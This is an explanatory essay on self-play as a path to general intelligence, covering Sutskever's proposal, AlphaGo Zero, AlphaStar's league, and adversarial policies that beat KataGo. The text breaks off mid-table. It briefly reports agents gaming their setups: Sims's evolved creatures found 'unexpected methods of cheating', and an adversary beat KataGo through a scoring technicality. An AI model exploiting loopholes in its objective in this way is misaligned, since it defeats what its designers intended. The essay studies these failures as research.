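# Self-play in open-ended multi-agent environments as a route to general intelligence

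## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Self-play means training an AI system against or alongside copies of itself. The method has produced champion-level programs for Go and the video game Dota 2. Some researchers propose taking it much further by putting many learning agents into a rich simulated world, where each agent's progress gives the others a harder problem, and running the process until something generally intelligent emerges. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its research director, made the best-known case for this in 2017 and 2018. He has since voiced doubts, but the start-up Ineffable Intelligence is now pursuing a related idea.

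General intelligence here means competence across many unfamiliar tasks. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines intelligence as "the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments". An autocurriculum is the sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another. By either definition of intelligence, a program that beats everyone alive at Go but can do nothing else is not very intelligent. Self-play has long produced mastery of single games, but the proposal needs it to produce competence across many tasks.

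### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them, such as a program that controls the joints of a simulated robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. In a game, it might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, changing its policy so that it collects more reward.

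Sutskever, in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT in February 2018, boiled the method down to a few steps. Add some randomness to the agent's actions, compare the result with what you expected, and if it was better, change the weights so that the agent takes those actions more often. In symbols, let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. A standard method, the policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

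(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the reward that followed, b is the reward expected beforehand, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. A pleasant surprise therefore raises the action's probability and an unpleasant one lowers it.

In self-play, a network plays against itself or an earlier copy of itself. Its famous successes are mostly in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both lose out if they fail to strike a deal, but every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. The distinction matters because the societies Sutskever had in mind would run on trade and negotiation, while the evidence for self-play came largely from zero-sum games.

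### Evolved creatures and a backgammon program

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, let simulated creatures fight over a cube. A "genome" specified both a creature's body and the network that drove its muscles. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

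1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

and the other got the same formula with the distances swapped, so a creature gained as much by keeping its rival away as by getting close. Sims typically kept the best fifth of a population of 300, bred and mutated them to refill it, and repeated this for around a hundred generations.

Sims's virtual creatures competed for a cube without being programmed with ways to move or compete. Some evolved to crawl or roll to the cube, some covered it with their bodies, and the overall winner batted it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. The video on Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating". Some runs produced an arms race, in which the lead passed back and forth between two species as each evolved an answer to the other. In other runs, one species got ahead early and its rival never mounted a challenge. Most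 creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did.

Sims used evolution, with no learning during a creature's life. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the same period, joined self-play to reinforcement learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains the procedure. A neural network took in a board position and estimated how the game would end. After each roll of the dice, the program scored every legal move and played the one with the best estimate, for both sides. It then corrected its earlier estimates towards the newest one:

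change in w = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here w is the set of weights, Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and the sum runs over all moves k up to t. The constant α sets the size of each correction, and λ sets how far back it reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced Yₜ₊₁. This method gets around a problem in most games, where the reward comes only at the end and the learner has to work out which of fifty or sixty moves led to it.

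TD-Gammon's network began with random weights, so both sides played at random and early games could last thousands of moves. With only the raw board as input, a network trained on 200,000 games still reached a strong intermediate level. Tesauro then added hand-written features that encoded expert concepts, and the program came close to the best human players. He reported a net loss of 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie, although Sutskever said in his MIT lecture that TD-Gammon beat the world champion. For some opening rolls, experts dropped a move that had been their near-universal choice for 30 years because TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another.

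Tesauro partly credited TD-Gammon's success to the dice, which kept pushing the program into new positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may visit only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to hold up against itself. Pollack and Blair produced a competitive backgammon player without reinforcement learning, using simple hill-climbing, in which small random changes are made to a network and those that help it win are kept. They argued that TD-Gammon owed its success more to the co-evolutionary set-up and to backgammon itself than to Tesauro's learning method, and pointed out that similar breakthroughs in other games had not followed. On this account, competition contributed much of the success, which is encouraging for the larger proposal, but so did the choice of a game that happened to suit self-play.

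### Sutskever's case

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, and OpenAI was training a Dota 2 bot. That June, OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) described worlds where agents compete for resources as "stepping stones on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Four days later Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Greg Brockman an update with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post about its legal fight with Musk.

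Sutskever called self-play in multi-agent worlds "magical". However smart the agents are, they face a challenge matched to their ability, which they can meet only by outsmarting one another. Children find each other's company challenging, and so would a collection of superintelligences. Self-play also gets "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

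In an email of 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to have an actual chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find that algorithm within two to four further years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation", which would be between 2023 and 2025. He also listed abilities that nobody knew how to build, including curiosity and the use of one piece of knowledge to learn another, and mentioned that people could still beat the Dota bot "by playing weirdly".

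The programme of NeurIPS's *Metalearning Symposium* (2017) lists a twenty-minute talk by Sutskever titled "Self-Play". He followed it with the MIT lecture in February 2018 and then a talk at the ScaledML conference, transcribed by Hart (2018) in *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*. The 2018 talks start from the practical problem that anyone building an intelligent system must decide what to teach it. In self-play, the agents take over that job. Sutskever showed a clip of an iguana escaping from snakes. Faster snakes put pressure on iguanas to improve and vice versa, potentially without limit. Self-play also keeps the difficulty appropriate. A beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were better than others, whereas an agent playing its equal wins about half the time at any level of skill.

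Self-play also turns computing power into data. Good data is hard to get, but Sutskever expected processors to become much faster and cheaper. An agent that plays itself produces new experience for as long as the machines run, and the standard of play rises as the agent improves. OpenAI's later system for the full five-a-side version of Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019. Over ten months, it learned from batches of about two million frames of play every two seconds, more than any archive of human games could have supplied.

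The last step was the most speculative. Human brains have grown quickly over the past two million years, and Sutskever theorized that at some point standing in the tribe began to matter more for survival than lions and tigers did. A slightly larger brain would then have been worth having, because the main problem was other creatures with large brains. If the same pressure works in simulation, it should produce a "society of agents" with language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. When a member of the MIT audience asked about cooperation, Sutskever replied that "we will get cooperation whether we like it or not", because it would be the winning strategy in a sufficiently open-ended game.

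OpenAI's own experiments at the time were less reassuring. In one simple game, a speaker had to tell a listener which landmark to go to. With ordinary training methods, the listener often learned to ignore a speaker whose messages were inconsistent, which left the speaker without feedback to improve. The researchers made progress by giving each agent a "critic", used only during training, that had access to every agent's observations and actions. Competition had not produced even this simple language without help, and justice systems are much further off.

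### The prediction of fast gains

OpenAI's Dota bot had gone from random play to world-champion level in about five months. Sutskever then forecast that if a society of agents is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge, and if the Dota experience carries over once all the details are right, agents in such a society should also gain competence very rapidly.

The Dota record is weaker support for this than it looks. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that had learned the one-against-one game "from scratch by self-play". OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, gave a fuller account. In early June the bot beat a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players, and by 11 August it had beaten several of the best professionals in the world. But OpenAI attributed these gains to every part of the system, including new features, better algorithms and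 more computing power, and described the approach as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". Staff drew up the list of item combinations that the bot could buy, and added one after a professional used it to win. They also trained an opening manoeuvre separately and rewarded the bot for basic measures such as its health, as well as for winning.

The five months measure how fast a team of engineers could improve a self-play system at one game. I know of no reason to expect agents left to each other to improve at the same rate. The bot's skill was also patchy. OpenAI invited players at a tournament to beat it by any means, and over more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to lead a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell.

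### Getting useful work out of the agents

A society of agents could become extremely good at living in its own world without learning to do what people need. Sutskever said the biggest open question in the research was how to train agents by self-play so that they could then solve "a battery of tasks that is useful for us", which people outside that world would specify.

The evidence came from a pair of simulated humanoids that had learned to wrestle by trying to push each other out of a ring. With its opponent removed, a wrestler kept its balance under large random forces. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports that agents trained only to walk fell over at once in the same test. This is transfer, the use of skills from one setting in another, but the two settings are very similar, since a random force acts on the agent much like a shove from a wrestler. Sutskever conceded at MIT that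 it is "a little hard to control what the skills will be". At ScaledML he said that nobody had yet taken an agent out of self-play and fine-tuned it on a useful task that was otherwise out of reach.

Sutskever hoped that simulation would work like school. Agents would learn to solve problems, negotiate and persist, then enter a world where many of their assumptions were false and keep learning there. On this view, the simulation need not copy reality closely, but the learning algorithms must be able to keep what is useful and replace the rest.

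### The parts that must all work

The proposal has five working parts, and a failure in any of them could stop it:

- The opponents must keep improving in ways that call for new skills. OpenAI's wrestlers at first learned policies that countered one particular opponent and failed against others, and the researchers had to give each agent a varied set of rivals.
- The worlds must always hold more to learn. Noughts and crosses does not: two perfect players draw every game, and further practice teaches them nothing.
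- The reward must favour intelligent behaviour where no rulebook declares a winner. Sutskever noted that reinforcement learning assumes the environment hands out the reward, while people have to work it out from their senses. Human judges can supply one for a narrow goal, and about 500 of their choices between pairs of clips taught a simulated leg to do a backflip.
- The partners must prepare an agent for dealing with others, including humans. An agent that has only met its own copies may pick up habits and signals that nobody else shares.
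- The starting point must put useful behaviour within reach. The Dota bot began from nothing, but an agent could also begin with what a language model has learned from human text. Sutskever told the MIT audience that simply training bigger, deeper language models would go "surprisingly far", and of the forecasts in that lecture this is the one that has held up best.

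## How self-play sets its own difficulty, and how it stalls

Self-play repeats four steps: the current player plays games against itself, the rules score the games, the training algorithm updates the network, and the updated network becomes the next opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example, because it learned only from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with the rules of Go, the positions of the stones and random weights.

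### The loop in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability pₐ for each move a, plus a value v, its forecast of the winner. AlphaGo Zero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte-Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations. At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest

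Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U shrinks with each try, which shifts the search towards moves it has tried less often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update Q for the moves that led there. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks its move, favouring those the search tried most.

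At the end of the game, every position in it gets a score z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where πₐ is the probability the search gave to move a. The squared difference penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The sum penalises the network for giving different probabilities from the search, and the constant c controls a penalty on large weights.

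The network improves by imitating a somewhat stronger version of itself, one that searches ahead and so usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. DeepMind (2017) described the gain in each round as small, but the gains build on one another.

The last step is to replace the opponent. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far generated all the self-play games, and a newly trained network replaced it only after winning 55% of the games in an evaluation match.

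AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Within 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

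AlphaGo Zero's play changed as it got stronger. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. But it grasped "ladders", forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn them early.

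Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It played better at first and was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. Much of the final program's strength also came from search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

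AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the 55% test and kept updating one network, which always played against its latest version. They used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero passed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours, the champion shogi program Elmo in under two, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. In matches of 100 games, the finished versions lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and beat an AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40.

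AlphaZero's method was general, but it trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The search also relied on exact rules to predict the result of each move. An agent in an open-ended world would have to learn how its world works or manage without this kind of lookahead.

### Why a second player matters

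Leibo and colleagues explain the appeal of self-play with a thought experiment in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. Suppose Go were a solitaire game in which you placed black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution would be to line the edge of the board with stones, and once you had found it there would be nothing left to learn. With a second player placing a white stone after each black one to block that solution, Go becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

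"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" argues that an agent alone in a fixed environment can become only as clever as the environment demands, so researchers who want cleverer agents must keep building new environments. The paper calls this the "problem problem". Putting other learners in the environment eases it, because they supply new tasks as they improve.

Self-play also changes how agents explore. A reinforcement learner normally faces a trade-off between exploiting the best action it knows and trying others that might be better. When opponents keep changing, the action that used to be best stops working, so even an agent that only pursues reward ends up in new situations. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". AlphaGo Zero, for example, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that human players use, then abandoned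 some of them for variations that worked better against stronger versions of itself.

A second player is not enough to keep the difficulty rising, however, as noughts and crosses shows. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that an autocurriculum can keep repeating the same few challenges. Whether it does depends partly on the game and partly on which opponents the learner faces.

### What a zero-sum game guarantees

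Two-player zero-sum games come with a guarantee that most other games lack. Suppose player 1 chooses among its strategies with probabilities x, player 2 does the same with probabilities y, and u(x, y) is player 1's average winnings. For any game with finitely many strategies, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y) = v

The number v is the value of the game. Player 1 could announce its probabilities in advance and still average at least v, however player 2 responded. Player 2 could likewise announce its own and keep player 1's average at or below v. When both use these probabilities, neither gains by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

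The theorem gives self-play a fixed target. The exploitability of a strategy x is

v − minᵧ u(x, y)

or how far the best possible opponent can push player 1's winnings below the value of the game. At zero, the strategy is safe against every opponent, including those it has never met. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that covers all players at once:

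NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ maxσ′ᵢ uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

Here σ is the set of all players' strategies, σ₋ᵢ is that set without player i's strategy, and each term is what player i could gain by switching to its best reply. In a two-player zero-sum game, the total equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

Without the zero-sum condition, an equilibrium strategy is no longer safe if the other players follow a different equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has mastered one is in trouble where everyone else does the other.

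The theorem promises that a safe strategy exists. It does not promise that a given training loop will find it.

### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Suppose we score a win in rock-paper-scissors as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The value of the game is 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Now suppose each new player is trained to be the best reply to the latest one. If the first player always picks rock, the next always picks paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Every new player beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rate against the previous version would suggest perfect progress. But the three-hundredth player is as easy to beat as the first, with an exploitability of 1.

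The remedy is to answer the average of all past play, a method called fictitious play. Start again with rock, and move on to a different reply whenever two are equally good. The learner then plays paper three times or so, then scissors three times, then rock, and so on. The totals develop like this:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
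| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 0.003 |

The individual replies never converge, but their average approaches one third each. A system trained this way therefore has to keep its old policies or train a network to imitate their mixture.

The simple cycle of rock, paper and scissors also averages a third each, but it matches the equilibrium only by luck. If a win with rock scored 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The simple cycle would still average a third each, and an opponent who always played rock would gain an average of a third of a point per game against it. Fictitious play would find the new proportions, since it converges to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

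### Larger pools of opponents

In a neural network, cycling usually occurs together with forgetting. Training changes the weights to beat current opponents and does nothing to preserve skills that only mattered against earlier ones, so an old strategy can return and win.

A learner can also fit its partner too closely. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a maze, with a point for each successful tag. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the average total score fell from 30.44 with the original partners to 20.03 with the new ones, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, where agents saw less of what was happening, the loss was 72%. Swapping partners made almost no difference in two other games, collecting apples and walking to a destination, where agents hardly needed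 to react to each other.

Their remedy, Policy Space Response Oracles, builds up a pool of policies:

1. Start with one policy per player, such as random play.
2. Simulate games between the policies in the pool and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in its own right, and work out how often each player should use each of its policies.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions.
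5. Add it to the pool and return to step 2.

Step 3 can weight past policies in different ways. Putting all the weight on the latest one reproduces the cycling learner, and weighting them all equally gives fictitious play. Using the table's Nash equilibrium as the weights works well for rock-paper-scissors. Starting from rock, the method adds paper, then scissors, and then stops because no reply can beat an even mixture of the three.

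Rock-paper-scissors also shows the method's weakness, since it had to list every strategy in the game before it could not be exploited. That is infeasible in a large game, so researchers hope that a small pool will cover the strategies that matter. A version that uses less computation, with ten levels of policy trained in parallel, cut the laser-tag losses from 34% to 6% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. In a six-card form of poker, both versions improved quickly and then levelled off. A rival method based on fictitious play ended up less exploitable, though both versions won more against weak opponents. Researchers are still working on variants, including the one in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

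The most ambitious pool belonged to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Players build up an economy and an army in real time, seeing only part of the map, and every style of army has some other style that beats it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a "league" of twelve agents with different jobs:

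- Three main agents, one for each of the game's "races", tried to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as further opponents. In half of its games, a main agent A met a past player B drawn with probability

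f(P[A beats B]) / Σ꜀ f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ

The sum runs over all the candidates C, and k sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. With k = 2, an opponent that A beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent it always beats never comes up. Another 35% of games were ordinary self-play, and most of the rest were against past exploiters and old opponents that the agent could no longer beat. Once an exploiter had succeeded, it was reset to its starting weights so that it could find a different weakness.

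After 44 days of training on 32 chips per agent, the league had produced almost 900 players. The main agents reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The league showed little sign of cycling. The exploiters did worse over time, and the league's equilibrium gave hardly any weight to old players. In a smaller comparison, plain self-play also produced strong agents, but they lost more often to their own past versions.

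AlphaStar is nevertheless weak evidence that agents can learn from competition alone, because every agent started by imitating people. Imitating 971,000 human games was enough to produce a player better than 84% of ranked humans. Later training penalized agents for straying from the imitated policy and based some of their rewards on following human build orders. Vinyals and colleagues found this human data critical. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse if it switches to aircraft and flies them badly, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to fly them well. New opponents can make an old strategy fail, but that is little help if the agent is unlikely to find a better one by chance.

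The Grandmaster rating also did not measure how exploitable AlphaStar was. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that this did not directly test how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly. Players had soon found weaknesses in OpenAI's Dota bot, which the public could play as often as they liked.

### The shape of a game

AlphaGo Zero improved steadily by playing against its best version so far, but AlphaStar needed a league. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation. It describes the strategies in a game as forming the shape of a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle,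 where many styles counter each other. It narrows again near the top because the best players have few weaknesses left for a rival style to exploit.

The middle can be enormously wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Each strategy starts by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identification number, and reads its opponent's number in the same way. Both then look up who should win in a shared table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can assign any winner to each pair, so it can be filled in to produce the cycle. Nobody would play like this, but the number of strategies makes it impossible to train against every possible style.

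A learner has to face enough styles at its own level that it can beat them all only by improving. To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled between strategies, but nearly all those above a critical size, which depended on the game, reached the best strategies. A learner that starts at a high level, thanks to search or imitation of people, needs fewer opponents because there are fewer styles at that level. That would explain AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress and part of why human data helped AlphaStar.

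*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human games for every year it examined. Cycling was greatest among players rated roughly 1300 to 1700, well below master level.

People chose these games, which is a problem for the larger proposal. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that we enjoy games in which practice is rewarded and different styles can succeed, and those features produce the spinning top. Games that mathematicians invented to study strategy often have other shapes. In one, the Disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. A simulated society has not been selected over centuries for people's enjoyment, so its designers could not assume that it narrows towards the top.

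### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. If strong players have few weaknesses left, a superhuman program like KataGo should be very hard to exploit. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly, but the results of an opponent trained to beat it give a lower bound.

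Researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and during its search it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to the strongest.

The first adversary was trained with 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor, 0.13% of what KataGo's training had used. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. A hand-written fix completely stopped this strategy, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the fixed program.

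This second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

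The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which is superhuman and beats those amateurs. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the strictest form of the spinning-top model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it, so the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs would all have to share a layer. A looser form, which compares whole groups of strategies, avoids that conclusion. Even so, a high rating doesn't prove that a program has reached the narrow part of the spinning top.

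People can use the attack too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players used the attack against several other leading programs. Wang and colleagues also cite parallel work by Timbers and colleagues, whose trained attacker won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that was using search.

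### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a defended version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One was KataGo's own, after at least another seven months of training. For another, they ran an arms race of nine rounds, in which an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender learned to beat the attacker. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the usual design was to blame. All three lost to newly trained attackers:

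| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | New trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
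| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by an attacker from outside the race | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The outside attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the computation it took to train the defender. The arms race had also put 18 times as much computation into finding attacks as into learning to resist them. The race was a small version of AlphaStar's league, with one exploiter at a time, so its failure is a reason to doubt that a few exploiters are enough.

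Other games besides Go have this problem. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, examined TiZero, a strong agent for a football video game. His method varied the positions of the ball and players, and collected situations in which another policy would have done better than TiZero. It found a varied set of weaknesses, including mistakes with the offside rule.

### Mistakes that both players share

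With the network design ruled out as the sole explanation, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause, though they could not exclude a problem with deep learning in general. Their suspicion makes sense because self-play corrects a mistake when the opponent punishes it, and the opponent has the same network. If that network wrongly judges rings of stones to be safe, it will not attack them, and the player who builds one goes unpunished. Matched opponents keep the difficulty right, as Sutskever argued, but they also share blind spots, so a mistake like this can persist through millions more games.

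This limits what we can infer from a high level of play. Self-play has produced great skill against the kinds of opponents seen in training and against human experts who play in similar ways. But even in a game with perfect information, simple rules and a clear winner, it has not produced a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which is possible under the minimax theorem. An open-ended world would have many more situations that the agents never create for one another.

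The conditions favoured the attackers, who could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, while KataGo could not learn from its defeats. A human champion who lost to the same trick twice would study it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update as it meets new attacks, or using methods such as Policy Space Response Oracles to find the weaknesses during training. Either might work, and it is encouraging that any one fixed attack is easy to defend against.

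The way the defences failed is more worrying for anyone hoping for general intelligence, because the programs had learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning the general idea of a ring. They had trained on a great many examples, yet a ring of a different size, or with different stones inside it, could still beat them. Human novices can learn to deal with the ring attack from a short explanation, and the later variants look much the same to people and are no harder for them to answer.

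## What agents learned by competing in simulated physical worlds

A Go program chooses among the moves the rules allow, but self-play as a route to general intelligence needs agents that find new uses for their own bodies and the objects around them. The hope that competition can teach this rests mainly on two OpenAI projects. In 2017, agents with simulated bodies learned to wrestle and take penalty kicks. In 2019, agents played hide-and-seek in teams, and the hiders learned to build forts while the seekers learned to climb into them with ramps.

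### Wrestling and penalty kicks

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues set up four games between pairs of simulated bodies, either four-legged "ants" with eight powered joints or humanoids with 17. In sumo, a player won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In the kicking game, one player tried to get a ball past the other into a goal. The other two games involved running past an opponent to reach the far side.

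The winner of a sumo bout got 1,000 points and the loser got −1,000. Both players got −1,000 for a draw, so neither had a reason to stall. This shared penalty also made sumo not quite zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

A kicker that flails at random will practically never score, and a reward for scoring then teaches it nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a temporary reward for basic skills and faded it out:

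rₜ = αₜ sₜ + (1 − αₜ) 1[t = T] R

Here sₜ is the temporary reward at step t, R is the reward for the result, and 1[t = T] is 1 at the last step of the game and 0 before it. For a humanoid wrestler, sₜ was 5 for staying upright or −5 for failing to, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact. The weight αₜ shrank steadily to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training (1,000 for the kicking game), each with about 410,000 steps of play. The temporary reward typically lasted for 10–15% of a run.

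The players learned many behaviours that were not written into either reward. Humanoid wrestlers took up a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the defender. Players that kept the temporary reward throughout training did much worse. Those wrestlers only stood up and walked to the centre, and the kicker trained this way carried the ball towards the goal with its body, which a properly trained defender easily stopped.

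The fading of the temporary reward shows that competition produced most of the skill. But Bansal and colleagues also found that without this reward, the players never got far enough to compete. The designers had to know that standing up was a good first step. Such a step is easy to identify for a wrestler but much harder for an agent in a simulated society, a problem studied in the theory of reward shaping.

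The choice of opponents also mattered. When each player trained against the other's latest version, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, as had happened to some of Sims's creatures. Bansal and colleagues instead drew opponents at random from versions between δv and v, where v is the number of the latest version and δ sets how far back to go. In matches between wrestlers trained with different values of δ, humanoids that had met only the latest opponent won 25% of their bouts, those that had met the most recent half of the history won 63%, and those that had met all of it won 35%. For ants, the whole history worked best, probably because an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over unaided and is useless as a sparring partner.

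Agents also needed the world to start with a little randomness and become more random during training. A kicker that always found the ball in the same place learned to kick it only from there, but one that faced fully random positions from the start did not learn to kick at all.

### How well the wrestlers withstood pushes

Bansal and colleagues measured how long a lone wrestler stayed up under random pushes, compared with a humanoid that had only learned to walk. After 50 steps to settle, each body received a push every 50 steps, which then faded by 10% a step. A trial lasted at most 500 steps, and these are the average numbers of steps before a fall:

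| Initial force of each push | Wrestler | Walker |
|---|---|---|
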